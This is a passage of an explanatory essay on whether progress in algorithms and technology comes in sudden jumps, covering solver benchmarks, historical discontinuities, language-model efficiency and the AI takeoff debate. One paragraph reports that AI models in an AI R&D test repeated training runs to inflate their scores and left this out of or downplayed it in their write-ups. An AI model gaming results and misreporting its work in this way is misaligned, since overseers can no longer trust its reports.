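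*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* used this kind of data to calculate that solvers doubled in speed every 13 months over 21 years. It called the trend surprisingly consistent and attributed this partly to the measure combining many problems of varying difficulty.

Even the average had one conspicuous jump, in 1998, when a CPLEX release was more than ten times as fast as the version before it. At the usual pace, a tenfold gain would have taken about three and a half years, so the jump was well short of a ten-year discontinuity. It also came from more than one advance. According to Bixby, researchers had published useful theory for 30 years, but almost none of it was used in commercial solvers, and the CPLEX team set out to include as much of it as possible at once.

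### Later tests on old and new computers

Two later studies separated software from hardware by running old programs on new machines. Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, also found a 1999 computer that could run modern solvers. They gave each solver 200 problems, with 15 minutes for each. The table shows how many the best solver of each generation finished:

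| | Best solver from 1996 to 2003 | Best solver from 2016 to 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 computer | 73 | 106 |
| 2019 computer | 93 | 195 |

Twenty years of better software therefore helped slightly more than twenty years of better hardware, and the two together helped far more than either alone. Chaff had been much faster in its designers' own tests, but on the old computer a version of it solved fewer of these problems than GRASP did, so the choice of test problems matters a great deal.

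Koch, Berthold and colleagues (2022) estimated in *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* that hardware became about 20 times faster at solving linear and integer programs over the two decades. Algorithms became about 50 times faster for integer programming and about nine times faster for linear programming, which allows fractions. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms contributed about 130% as much as hardware for integer programming and 73% as much for linear programming, which is broadly consistent with Grace's range.

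The factor of 50 covers only problems that the old solvers could finish within a day. None of the old solvers could solve 149 of the 240 problems in a standard collection, even on a modern computer. The new solvers took an average of 104 seconds on those 149. Koch and colleagues could have reported a speed-up from 37 to 8,125 by changing the time limit and the penalty for an unsolved problem, so they kept the two results separate.

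They also described how a hard problem typically progresses. It first goes from unsolvable to solved, almost always because of a better algorithm. Algorithms and hardware then make it steadily faster to solve until it is easy, after which further gains come mostly from hardware. A company with one such problem would therefore see a jump, even if the average solver had improved smoothly for years.

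More recent evidence also suggests that integer-programming solvers improved through many accumulated advances rather than a single breakthrough. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) estimates that these solvers have become between a thousand and a million times faster since the early 2000s, including gains from hardware, and concludes that "no single technique explains the gains".

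### Ten jumps of more than a century

AI Impacts cast its net much wider, across technologies from pyramids to particle accelerators. By April 2020 it had studied 38 trends in 21 areas (its announcement also gives the number as 37) and found ten events that clearly put a trend more than a century ahead:

| Event | What jumped |
|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure, from 13 to 62.5 metres |
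| SS *Great Eastern*, 1850s | Ship size, to about five times the previous record weight |
| First Atlantic telegraph, 1858 | Time to send a short message, from over a week to hours |
| Second Atlantic telegraph, 1866 | The same measure, after the first cable had failed |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Greatest altitude of a man-made object, to 42 kilometres |
| First non-stop Atlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing the ocean, about fourfold |
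| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Power per unit of weight, from about 2 to 4,500 times that of TNT |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Time to deliver a weapon from Moscow to New York, from 14 hours to 24 minutes |
| A new ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Highest working temperature, from about 30 to over 90 kelvin |

Another five events clearly put a trend 10 to 100 years ahead. A further 48 departed from the project's best guess by at least 10 years, but the earlier trends were too short, noisy or inconsistent to make those departures remarkable.

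Jumps were much more common in narrow measures than in broad ones. The 16 trends that tracked one feature of a product, such as the size of a ship, averaged 4.6 jumps each, counting the uncertain ones. The other 22 averaged 0.7. An engineer can often improve one feature greatly by sacrificing others. The Paris Gun, for example, fired small shells inaccurately and needed new barrels often, so it was a much smaller advance as a weapon than its altitude record suggests.

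Jumps also tended to come with lasting changes in the rate of progress. In 14 of the 15 trends that had a relatively sharp change in rate, at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. Grace called this a quick observation that someone should check, but reasoning models followed the same pattern, with a small initial jump and then much faster progress.

### Why a third is too high

Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, had at least one large and clear discontinuity. This is not a reliable estimate for technologies in general, because AI Impacts began by looking for inventions that seemed likely to have caused a jump, partly by offering a bounty for suggestions, and then chose measures that might reveal it.

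Suppose, for example, that 20 of 1,000 trends contain a large jump. People suggest ten of those because they are memorable, along with 20 of the 980 ordinary trends. A researcher who studies all 30 suggestions will find large jumps in a third of them, although only 2% of the 1,000 trends contain one.

AI Impacts therefore calls its result "a loose upper bound" on how often jumps occur in similar trends. Even this bound is rough, because the project studied some trends for only part of their history and may have missed jumps. The trends also overlap. Three measure how fast people, messages or weapons could cross the Atlantic, and together account for four of the ten events.

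In *A prior for technological discontinuities*, Sempere (2020) tried to reduce the bias by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list whose editors presumably weren't thinking about jumps. He judged that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably had not. He called 12 of them big (24% of the list) and guessed that about a third of those would survive a thorough check, which gives about four in 50, or 8%.

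Sempere's sample is less biased, but his measurements are weaker. He relied mostly on Wikipedia articles and his own judgement, and acknowledged that his interest in discontinuities might make him see too many. He rated seven of the eight technologies that AI Impacts had already studied as plausibly big jumps, but AI Impacts had found discontinuities in only three of the eight. Some of his categories, such as aviation, are also broad enough to include many separate chances for a jump.

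### How planes overtook ships all at once

The first non-stop Atlantic flight is a good example of steady progress causing a jump. Ships had been getting gradually faster for about 80 years when John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew across in 1919. The flight took around 16 hours, at about four times the average speed of the fastest passenger liner. AI Impacts calculated a discontinuity of 351 years for the speed at which a military load could cross.

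Planes were faster than ocean liners before they could cross the ocean. The Wright brothers' plane of 1903 had a top speed of about 30 miles an hour, a speed the fastest liners did not average until around 1909. An ocean crossing at that speed would have been about six years ahead of the trend for ships, but the plane could fly only a few hundred feet, and the crossing required about 1,600 miles.

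For the next 16 years planes improved in both speed and range, but the crossing record didn't reflect these gains because no plane had enough range to cross the Atlantic. When one did, the record jumped by all the accumulated gains in speed at once. Someone could have predicted roughly when the jump would come and how large it would be by tracking both the speed and range of planes, but not by tracking only Atlantic crossings.

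This is a threshold crossing in which the technical record jumped because it counted only machines that met a separate requirement. It differs from a falling price reaching what customers will pay, which makes sales jump without a jump in the technology.

### None of the 63 events was software

All ten events in the table involved physical objects or materials. The other 53 were more varied, and included Columbus's second voyage and laboratory techniques for slowing light, but none was software. Only two of the 21 areas, image recognition and chess, were about software, and neither had a discontinuity of even ten years. None of the 12 technologies that Sempere rated as big jumps, which include printing, radar and the transistor, is an algorithm.

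This is weak evidence that software progresses smoothly. Even if software trends were as likely to jump as the others in AI Impacts' collection, there would be a 47% chance that neither of two trends had a large, clear discontinuity, and about a 22% chance that neither had any discontinuity. The project didn't measure the FFT, public-key encryption or turbo codes. Its results provide a good deal of evidence about ships and buildings but very little about the kind of advance that might open a market for an algorithm.

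### Sherry and Thompson's 113 algorithm families

Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, studied only algorithms and chose their cases more systematically. They listed every problem discussed in 57 textbooks from 11 branches of computing, then searched more than 1,100 research papers for improvements. This gave them 113 algorithm families, each containing the algorithms that solve one problem.

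They counted an algorithm as an improvement only if it reduced how quickly the worst-case number of steps grows with the size of the problem. To get a yearly rate, they used this formula:

yearly improvement = (old steps ÷ new steps)^(1/years) − 1

One of their examples is finding the run of consecutive numbers in a list that has the highest total, when some numbers are negative. The first algorithm, in 1977, tried every possible run and added up each one from scratch. Researchers found three better methods by 1982:

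| Growth in steps | List of 1,000 numbers | List of a million numbers |
|---|---|---|
| n³ | 10⁹ | 10¹⁸ |
| n² | 10⁶ | 10¹² |
| n log n | 10⁴ | 2 × 10⁷ |
| n | 10³ | 10⁶ |

The total gain was a millionfold for the short list and a trillionfold for the long one, or an average of 39% and 93% a year over the 42 years from 1977 to 2019. But all of it came in the first five years, and none has come since, because any method has to read each number at least once. Sherry and Thompson found that algorithms in general have "large, but infrequent improvements", unlike hardware, which improved smoothly.

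Just under half of the algorithm families in the survey improved little or not at all, even for large problems, while 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year. Those 14% were mostly problems whose first algorithm took exponential time and whose later ones did not. In 1971 alone, for example, the time needed to arrange a list for the fastest possible look-ups fell from exponential to n³ and then to n log n, a gain that no improvement in hardware could have matched.

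The rest of the families lay in between, and the size of the problem made a large difference:

| Size of problem | Improvement of the middle-ranked family | Families that improved faster than hardware |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6% a year | 18% |
| 1 million | 15% a year | 30% |
| 1 billion | 28% a year | 43% |

The FFT's advantage grew with the length of the record for the same reason. An algorithm that transforms a field with large amounts of data may be of little use where data is scarce.

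The survey also gives a near base rate for algorithms. A family whose best algorithm took about n³ steps had a 1.55% chance each year of moving to n², or roughly one such move every 65 years. The chance of moving from n² to n was 0.5% a year. In the 1970s researchers improved 34% of the families known by then, but that share fell in later decades, perhaps because some algorithms were already as good as possible or because researchers had moved on to approximate methods.

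Counting steps this way ignores constant factors, which can make an impressive algorithm useless. Some methods of multiplying matrices have such large constants that, as far as Sherry and Thompson know, nobody has ever used them. Sherry and Thompson checked the first and last algorithms in 65% of the families and found almost no general tendency for the constants to grow, though they warned that the families they couldn't check might be worse.

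Their earlier draft used 128 families and reached nearly the same result, with 13% in the fastest group. This suggests the finding doesn't depend on exactly which problems they included, but the draft isn't an independent replication.

### Why one survey looks smooth and another lumpy

Grace found gradual progress while Sherry and Thompson found rare leaps, largely because they measured different things. Practical benchmarks record how long a program takes on particular problems, so they reflect even small improvements in the code. A worst-case measure changes only when someone proves a better bound, so progress on it always appears as a jump.

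SAT is the clearest example of a practical gain that Sherry and Thompson's measure would miss. Solvers could handle about a hundred times as many variables in 2001 as in 1986, but they all still took exponential time in the worst case. Sherry and Thompson count a move from one exponential algorithm to another as no improvement, since the hardest large problems remain out of reach, so clause learning and Chaff would score zero.

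They also excluded methods that give approximate answers or have no guarantee of finding the best one. Practical solvers routinely use these shortcuts, called heuristics. For example, an integer-programming solver may use one to find a good plan quickly, then rule out every group of plans that can't beat it. Developers can add dozens of heuristics one by one, which makes progress look gradual.

The survey is the best available evidence on how often exact algorithms improve sharply, but this exclusion leaves out many of the algorithms that have recently made money. Of the cases in earlier sections, the FFT fits Sherry and Thompson's definition well. Face detection, AlexNet, AlphaFold and language models do not, because no algorithm can guarantee the right answer to questions such as "is this a face?" or "what should the next word be?"

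A commenter on *a prior for technological discontinuities* argued that almost anything can look continuous with enough hindsight and enough variables, and that it is more useful to ask whether a development surprised other groups. Sempere replied that he had not searched for ways to make his cases look smooth. Still, the objection has some force for markets, because customers don't usually follow research benchmarks but do notice when a product starts to solve their problem.

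### Nobody measured revenue

None of these surveys recorded sales, profits or the number of paying customers, so they can't show how often an algorithm makes a niche field commercially viable. AI Impacts came closest to commercial data by looking at the price of books in England, which seems to have dropped sharply after the invention of printing. But prices had fallen by a similar amount not long before, apparently when paper replaced parchment, so AI Impacts did not count the later fall as a clear discontinuity.

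A large technical jump can fail commercially. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of the trend in ship size, but its owners never filled its holds and sold it after years of losses. It was useful mainly for laying telegraph cables.

A market can also exist long before the jump. In the late 1960s, British Petroleum was using integer programming to plan investments in refineries, and Britain's National Coal Board was using it to decide which mines to close. The tenfold improvement in CPLEX came three decades later and made the software useful for many more problems.

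In 1984 Narendra Karmarkar published a celebrated method for linear programming, a field with an obvious market. The method was practical and had a much better worst-case guarantee than its predecessor. AT&T built a system called KORBX to exploit it, but according to Bixby the attempt largely failed. Other researchers connected Karmarkar's idea with earlier work and developed better versions. Renewed interest also led to major improvements in the simplex method, the standard approach since 1947. By the early 1990s two rival products, CPLEX and IBM's OSL, dominated the field, and both offered improved versions of the simplex method.

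## How much of language-model progress came from a few advances

Sherry and Thompson's survey did not cover language models. Researchers measure progress in these models by how much less compute a newer method needs to predict text as well as an older one.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) compares 231 models from 2012 to 2023 by their loss, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability a model gave to the word that came next. A model that typically gives the right word a probability of 5% has a loss of 3.0, and one that gives it 10% has a loss of 2.3. The paper fits a formula relating loss to the number of weights, the amount of training text and the year.

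By one estimate, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every 8.4 months, with a plausible range of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Extrapolating a similar rate from 2014 to 2023 gives a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency, though later papers often quote this figure for 2012 to 2023. The compute developers used grew about a million-fold from 2014 to 2023, so on a logarithmic scale it contributed slightly more to progress than algorithms did.

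The 22,000-fold gain was estimated rather than observed, and Ho and colleagues pointed out that their data contained no gain of even 10,000-fold. Their formula also assumed that a better method reduces the compute needed by the same factor at every scale, which they warned was probably wrong. They estimated the Transformer's compute-equivalent gain at 7.2, with a range of 3.3 to 45.7. That was about a fifth of the total on a logarithmic scale, or nearly two years of progress, so most of the gain seemed to come from many smaller steps.

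### From a running memory to attention

Before the Transformer, the leading language models mostly used long short-term memory (LSTM), a design from 1997. An LSTM reads one word at a time and keeps a memory, which is a list of numbers of fixed length. At each word it updates every number in the list:

new memory = f × old memory + i × new information

The network calculates f and i, which lie between 0 and 1, from the current word and its previous output. If f stays at 0.9, about 0.5% of the original number is left after 50 words. Training can teach the network to keep f close to 1 for important information, but everything it might need later still has to fit in a fixed-length list.

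The Transformer keeps a separate list of numbers for every word and looks back at all of them. Its attention step works like this:

1. From each word's list, calculate three new lists: a query, a key and a value.
2. Compare the current word's query with the key of each word up to that point. Multiply the matching numbers, add up the results, and divide by the square root of the list's length to get a score.
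3. Raise e to the power of each score, and divide by the total, so that the results become shares that add up to 1.
4. Add up the words' values, weighted by these shares.

In the sentence "The dog ignored the ball because it was tired", "it" might have a score of 2 with "dog", 1 with "ball" and 0 with "ignored". If we leave out the other words, these scores become shares of 67%, 24% and 9%, so the network adds mostly information about the dog to its list for "it". A Transformer makes several such comparisons in parallel in each layer, and large ones have dozens of layers.

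A transformer can use a word 500 places back as easily as the previous one, but the number of comparisons between words grows with the square of the text's length. The comparisons within a layer don't depend on one another, so they can run in parallel during training, whereas an LSTM has to finish the 499th word before it starts the 500th.

In 2014, translation researchers added attention to networks that had a running memory. Google's 2017 paper "Attention Is All You Need" introduced the Transformer and showed that a network could do without the running memory.

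### Removing one component at a time

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested the individual advances on a small modern Transformer with 3.6 million weights. The researchers replaced one component at a time with an older one and measured how much more compute the network needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

| Newer component | Factor by which it cuts compute |
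|---|---|
| Rescaling the numbers before each block of calculation instead of after it | 1.87 |
| An optimiser that sets a separate step size for each weight | 1.67 |
| A newer way of encoding the order of the words (rotary encoding) | 1.44 |
| A newer rule for each unit's output (SwiGLU) | 1.17 |
| A simpler formula for the rescaling | 1.09 |
| A different schedule for shrinking the training steps | Under 1.05 |

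Multiplying the gains from individual changes exaggerates the total. The gains from the changes to rescaling, word order, unit rule and schedule multiply to 3.55, but a Transformer with all of the old versions needed only 1.33 times as much compute as one with the new versions. When Gundlach and colleagues included the switch from the LSTM, the product was 21.7, but the measured gain was 7.9.

Their explanation is that the components of a system suit one another. A Model T engine might work worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T, so a test that swaps only the engine would overstate how much engines have improved. The same problem affects any company that adds up its efficiency gains from separate tests.

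The team took figures for three other kinds of advance from earlier studies instead of testing them. These were a factor of about 2 for mixture of experts (a design that uses only part of the network for each word), 3 for better training text, and 1.6 for better ways of cutting text into pieces. Multiplied by the measured 7.9, they give a gain of about 76, which is still 290 times smaller than the 22,000 to be explained.

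### An advantage that grows with compute

The missing factor might come from scale-dependent advances, whose compute-equivalent gain changes, and usually grows, with the amount of compute. Gundlach and colleagues looked for them by training LSTMs and Transformers in a range of sizes, from 1.6 million weights to 20.5 million for the LSTMs and 29 million for the Transformers. For each design they fitted the curve

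loss = 1.9 + A × C^(−α)

where C is the training compute and A and α are constants. The 1.9 is an estimate of the loss that no model can avoid, because text is never fully predictable. The exponent α was 0.093 for the modern Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. Ten times as much compute therefore removes 19% of the avoidable loss for the Transformer and 14% for the LSTM.

Setting the two curves equal shows that the compute an LSTM needs to match a Transformer grows as the Transformer's compute raised to the power 0.093 ÷ 0.067, or about 1.4. Each tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute therefore more than doubles the ratio of LSTM to Transformer compute.

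| Transformer's training compute | Gain over the LSTM |
|---|---|
| About 10¹⁵ calculations | 7.9 |
| About 3 × 10¹⁶ | 29 |
| Typical budget for 2017 | About 77 (extrapolated) |
| Typical budget for 2023, 1.3 × 10²² | 352 (extrapolated, for an early style of Transformer) |

The smaller refinements, by contrast, made little difference to the slope. A Transformer with the old components had an exponent of 0.089, almost the same as the modern Transformer's, and changing the optimiser also had little effect.

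### Rebalancing model size and data

Gundlach and colleagues identified one other scale-dependent advance, a correction to how developers divided compute between network size and training text. Training compute is roughly six times the number of weights multiplied by the number of pieces of training text, so a developer with more compute can train a bigger network or use more text. In 2020 OpenAI researchers recommended putting most of any increase into size. Under their formula, a developer with 100 times the compute would make the network 29 times larger and use only 3.5 times as much text.

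In 2022 a DeepMind team found that when compute grows a hundredfold, a model's weights and its training text should each grow about tenfold. To demonstrate this, the team trained Chinchilla, which had a quarter as many weights as DeepMind's earlier Gopher and more than four times as much training text. Chinchilla outperformed Gopher for about the same compute. Earlier advice on how to balance the two was based on small networks and on counts that left out some of the weights.

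According to the formula in Gundlach and colleagues' paper, the mistake wasted only about a fifth of the compute in a run of 10²⁰ calculations. At 1.3 × 10²² calculations it multiplied the compute needed by 3.7, and at 10²⁴ by about 18. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, suggests that nobody corrected the mistake for two years partly because it did little harm until training runs became huge, and because finding it required many expensive runs.

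### Where a 3,360-fold gain came from

Combining the advances at 2023 budgets gives a reconstructed gain of about 3,360:

| Source of the gain | Factor | Share on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| From the LSTM to an early Transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Rebalancing size and data | 3.7 | 16% |
| Everything else, mainly mixture of experts and the small refinements | 2.6 | 12% |

A logarithmic scale suits factors that multiply. On that scale, two advances account for 88% of the reconstructed gain, and the Transformer alone accounts for almost three-quarters. Progress in predicting text therefore looks much more concentrated than it did in the 2024 estimate.

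The reconstructed figure of 3,360 is still 6.5 times smaller than 22,000. Better data, which the reconstruction leaves out, could explain some of the gap, and so could many small innovations that nobody has tested. The 22,000 may also be too high, because it is based on the assumption that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. Those with the most compute may also have the best algorithms, which makes it hard to separate the effects of compute and algorithms. Gundlach and colleagues cite an analysis suggesting that correcting for this might reduce the estimate about tenfold.

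The reconstruction probably understates the Transformer's importance in one respect. It measures the number of calculations rather than the time they take, so it omits the benefit of letting thousands of chips work in parallel. Without that parallelism, developers could hardly have used the budgets of 2023.

### A long extrapolation from small models

The experiments took three days on eight graphics cards, and the largest networks had under 30 million weights. Reaching the amounts of computation used in 2023 meant extending the curves about 100,000-fold. If the curves still matched the results at 10¹⁶ calculations, the total gain would be 485 with a gap between the two exponents a quarter smaller, and 35,860 with a gap a quarter larger.

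The total gain is therefore very uncertain, but the share that came from a few advances is less so. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) quotes the same team's earlier estimates, a total of 6,930 and a scale-dependent part of 2,700. The team's estimate of the total has since halved, but the scale-dependent share, measured on a logarithmic scale, has only fallen from 89% to 88%. The two advances also still accounted for most of the gain when the team varied the exponents.

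A more serious concern is that the comparison may have been unfair to the LSTM. Researchers spent years learning how to train large Transformers and largely stopped doing the same for LSTMs, so better training settings might improve the LSTM's slope. On the other hand, both designs trained on passages of only 128 tokens, and attention should help more in longer documents, where an LSTM has to retain more information.

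### One idea that arrives over many years

A single advance can look like steady progress if its benefit grows with scale. Suppose developers had adopted the Transformer in 2017 and then changed nothing except their compute budgets, which grew about fourfold a year. In an example from Gundlach and colleagues, the Transformer's advantage over an LSTM would then grow by 63% a year. At that rate, it would be 19 times larger after six years. A statistician who assumed that a method saves the same factor at every scale would mistake this growth for six years of new advances.

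The answer also depends on the reference method. The models in that example combine a modern Transformer with mixture of experts. Their gain over an ordinary modern Transformer is a constant factor of two, so the rate of progress measured against that Transformer is zero. Neither rate is wrong, but a figure such as "63% a year" means little without its reference method.

The same problem makes it hard to say how large a discontinuity the Transformer was. At typical 2017 budgets its gain was about 77-fold, or 4.4 years of progress at the rate Ho and colleagues found. But that rate already includes the Transformer's growing advantage. Everything else produced a 2.6-fold gain over 11 years, or only about 9% a year. Measured against that pace, the Transformer would be worth some 50 years of progress. Ho and colleagues found much faster progress after the start of 2017 than before it, but the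 difference was small for the other cut-off years they tried.

Developers with large budgets gain most from this kind of advance. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that a decade of better algorithms made training thousands of times more efficient for a company at the frontier, but only about 20 times more efficient for a developer using 10¹⁶ calculations. Computers that double in speed every two years become 32 times faster in a decade, so the small developer gained less from algorithms than from hardware. The Transformer was public from the start, so secrecy does not explain the difference.

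Large developers are also better placed to notice such an advance. A method that looks mediocre in a small test might be far ahead at 1,000 times the compute, and only those who can afford the larger run will find out. If compute stopped growing, the measured efficiency gains from existing ideas would stop growing too, and new ideas of this kind would be harder to find.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts the evidence for scale-dependence but offers another explanation, that researchers may have found methods that suit large budgets because they expected budgets to grow. With fixed compute, they might have looked for methods that make better use of small runs, as some academic groups already do. If so, a limit on compute would slow progress less than the history suggests.

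### Better data and broader estimates

Byrnes reached a similar conclusion about algorithms, relying heavily on Gundlach and colleagues. He thinks improvements to the core learning method since 2018, apart from the Transformer and the rebalancing, amount to less than tenfold, or about 30% a year. He calls the eight-month halving time mostly an artefact of the method used to estimate it. He says he wrote quickly and has no experience of training language models, so his figures are best read as informed guesses.

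Byrnes checked his account against nanochat, a small language model that matches OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000, and training nanochat cost $73, a roughly 600-fold saving in seven years. Byrnes suggests that this saving combines a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 8 from better data, 5 from better learning methods, and 2.5 from software tuned to the chips. He chose these factors so that they would multiply to 600, so they show only that his account is possible.

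A researcher who worked on the 2024 estimate also points to the role of data in an essay on software progress for Epoch AI. He now guesses that the training compute needed for a given level of capability falls about tenfold a year, with a range of two- to 50-fold. At the tenfold rate, the gain over the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 would be roughly a million-fold, yet the two models' designs are not very different.

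Some of the progress may have come from better training data. Developers now filter their training text heavily, pay experts to write some of it, and generate more with other models. A small model can learn from a large one's output with very little compute. DistilBERT kept 97% of the performance of a larger model, BERT, with about 3% of the training compute, not counting the compute used to train BERT. Capabilities also improved over the year before the essay without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than scale-dependence does.

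*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimated a sixfold gain a year, based on how scores rise with compute within each of three generations of Meta's Llama models. Using only the latest generation would have raised the estimate to about 20-fold. The study had too little data to test whether the gain depends on scale.

| Estimate | Yearly gain | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 2.7-fold | Predicting text |
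| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1-fold | Predicting text, with budgets growing |
| Byrnes | 1.3-fold | Core learning methods since 2018, without the two large advances |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6-fold (1 to 50) | Benchmark scores |
| Epoch AI | 10-fold (2 to 50) | Capabilities, including training after the text-prediction stage |

The higher figures include more kinds of progress. A developer can choose training data that resembles the tasks in a benchmark, which raises the score without making the model much better at predicting ordinary text. The text-prediction estimates also exclude training for reasoning, which Epoch AI estimated was worth about a tenfold gain. So the finding that two advances dominate applies to how efficiently models learn to predict text, and may not hold for everything that has made them more useful since 2023.

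### Can AI invent the next training method?

If progress depends on a few good ideas, it matters whether AI systems can supply them. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, October 2026) reports a test for Epoch AI in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 were asked to invent a training method that would beat a strong existing one. Each model had 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access.

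The standard for comparison was a method that human researchers published in January 2026, too late for either model to have learned of it. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) addresses a weakness of training on checkable answers, which gives a model only one score for a whole attempt. But a failed program usually also produces an error message. The method shows the model this message, has it recalculate how likely each word of its attempt should have been, and trains it to make those better-informed predictions without the message. This teaches the model which parts of the attempt were wrong.

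By a generous estimate, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's improvement. But GPT-5.6 Sol's method slowed training, and after adjusting for that, Owen and Bye estimate 15%. Even this gain seems to have come from copying techniques the model had already learned. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

Both models also exaggerated their results. They repeated nearly identical training runs so that chance would produce a better score, which Fable 5 described in its working notes as a way "to fish for better checkpoints". Fable 5's write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's omitted them. People therefore had to check everything, which removes much of the benefit of automating the work.

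Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, had probably seen the human paper in training but still didn't match its result. Astra came closest, partly reconstructing the published method. Evidently it was hard to carry out a known idea as well as to come up with a new one.

One task can't settle the question, and the comparison was hard on the models because it set them against a published success without counting the ideas other researchers tried and dropped that month. But the human method was also a much smaller advance than the Transformer, so the test is no evidence that these models could produce something on that scale. AI systems did find a faster 3-SAT algorithm the same month, but a proof can be checked step by step, while testing a training method takes long experiments with noisy results.

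Models have done better at speeding up small, well-defined training tasks. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* (2026) reports that Fable set a record for training a small image classifier quickly. Two older models made mostly marginal gains, largely by shortening the training schedule. For comparison, *An apple picking model for AI R&D* (2026) counts Muon, an optimiser that people developed in 2024, among the deeper advances in a similar contest for small language models. Muon cut training time by 21%.

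Anthropic has said that Claude can handle the incremental work between major changes of approach, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*. In Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction, such work added only a factor of 2.6 in 11 years, though AI could do far more of it, and faster. The October scores may also soon be out of date. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported for the evaluation group METR, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the abilities AI research requires are improving fast and becoming harder to measure.

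## What the precedents imply for machine learning: the dispute since 2008

AI forecasters have argued since 2008 about whether machine learning could advance suddenly, as some smaller fields seem to have done. Takeoff is their term for the period when AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. One side expects takeoff to last years and to change the economy visibly as it happens. The other expects a new idea to turn fairly unimpressive systems into overwhelmingly capable ones within months or less.

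### From Hanson to "Takeoff speeds"

The first well-known debate was between the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, on a blog in 2008. According to Alexander (2022), in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Hanson compared AI to the Agricultural and Industrial Revolutions, in which each invention made others possible and no single moment was decisive. Yudkowsky thought that once researchers could build human-like AI, extra compute and the AI's own research would take it far past human ability within a few hours to a few years. Hanson also expected the first such systems to be copies of human brains, which now looks unlikely. Paul Christiano has since become the main defender of gradual progress.

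Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, argued that a slightly worse version of something is usually easier to build than the thing itself. He therefore expected someone to build a slightly worse AGI first, and that AGI would already transform the world. As a test of this view, he predicted that world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles within one year, which means growth will reach about 19% a year well before it reaches 100%. Output now doubles about every 25 years.

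Christiano is less certain than this may suggest, since he later gave the opposite outcome a probability of about 30%. He had also meant a one-year doubling without an earlier four-year doubling to describe a change more abrupt than any in history. He accepted that he had probably been wrong when a commenter pointed out that rough estimates of ancient output show two comparable accelerations around the start of farming.

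Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) went through the essay in an online chat, and several other researchers joined over the following weeks. Most of the arguments below come from those conversations and the comments on them.

### The argument from neglect

Christiano's use of historical precedents depends on a chain of reasoning that he never set out in quite this form:

1. Niche fields can jump, because people have tried very little in them.
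2. If a goal is obviously valuable, many people work on it and try every approach they can see.
3. They find the large, easy gains early, so later progress comes from many small improvements.
4. AI is valuable and crowded.
5. The next jumps in AI should therefore be small relative to the field.

Christiano used Go as an example of the first premise. In Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky, he attributed DeepMind's rapid gains to "extremely little investment in playing better go" beforehand. He distinguished innovations, which start small and rarely have a large effect at once, from industries, where many people work to improve the same thing. By 2021 he thought deep learning was a stereotypical industry.

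Yudkowsky disputed the second premise. He thought even financial markets, with huge numbers of well-paid traders, reacted late. He had read about the troubles of the Chinese property company Evergrande weeks before they shook share prices. If traders missed such things, he doubted that investors would reliably notice the best route to AGI. Christiano was unimpressed by the example because the market had fallen only 1.5%, after drifting down 2.5% over the previous two weeks.

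Yudkowsky and Christiano also argued about whether AI might still contain a secret, in the investor Peter Thiel's sense of an important fact that few people know although anyone could find it out. Yudkowsky took Christiano to believe that there could be a secret only because the industry was tiny and the invention was nearly worthless by itself. Christiano answered that the more people have searched an area, the more work a large improvement is likely to take. A recent counterexample is the rule for dividing compute between model size and training text, which the richest laboratories got wrong for two years, though the mistake did them little harm at first.

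The fourth premise is now hardly in doubt. The main question is whether the third holds, which depends on how possible gains vary in size.

### A toy model of a crowded field

Suppose a field makes n separate gains over ten years. The size of each is an independent random draw from an exponential distribution, in which small gains are common and very large ones are extremely rare. The largest gain's average share of the total is then

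(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n) ÷ n

The last column of the table converts that share into years of average progress.

| Gains in ten years | Largest gain's share of the total | Size of the largest gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 29% | 2.9 years |
| 100 | 5.2% | About 6 months |
| 1,000 | 0.75% | About 4 weeks |

This is a small example of the argument from neglect. More draws give more chances of a large gain, so the largest gain grows from 2.9 to 7.5 times the average. But the total grows much faster, so the jump looks smaller on a graph of the whole field.

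The result depends on how the sizes of the gains are distributed. Suppose instead that the chance of a gain larger than x falls in proportion to 1/√x, so that gains 100 times as large are only ten times as rare. The largest gain then averages about 63% of the total whether the field makes a thousand gains or a million, so adding researchers speeds up progress without making it smoother. The share stays this stable only when the tail of the distribution is so heavy that the average gain is infinite, which is impossible in a real field. But the share can still shrink so slowly that adding researchers barely smooths progress in practice.

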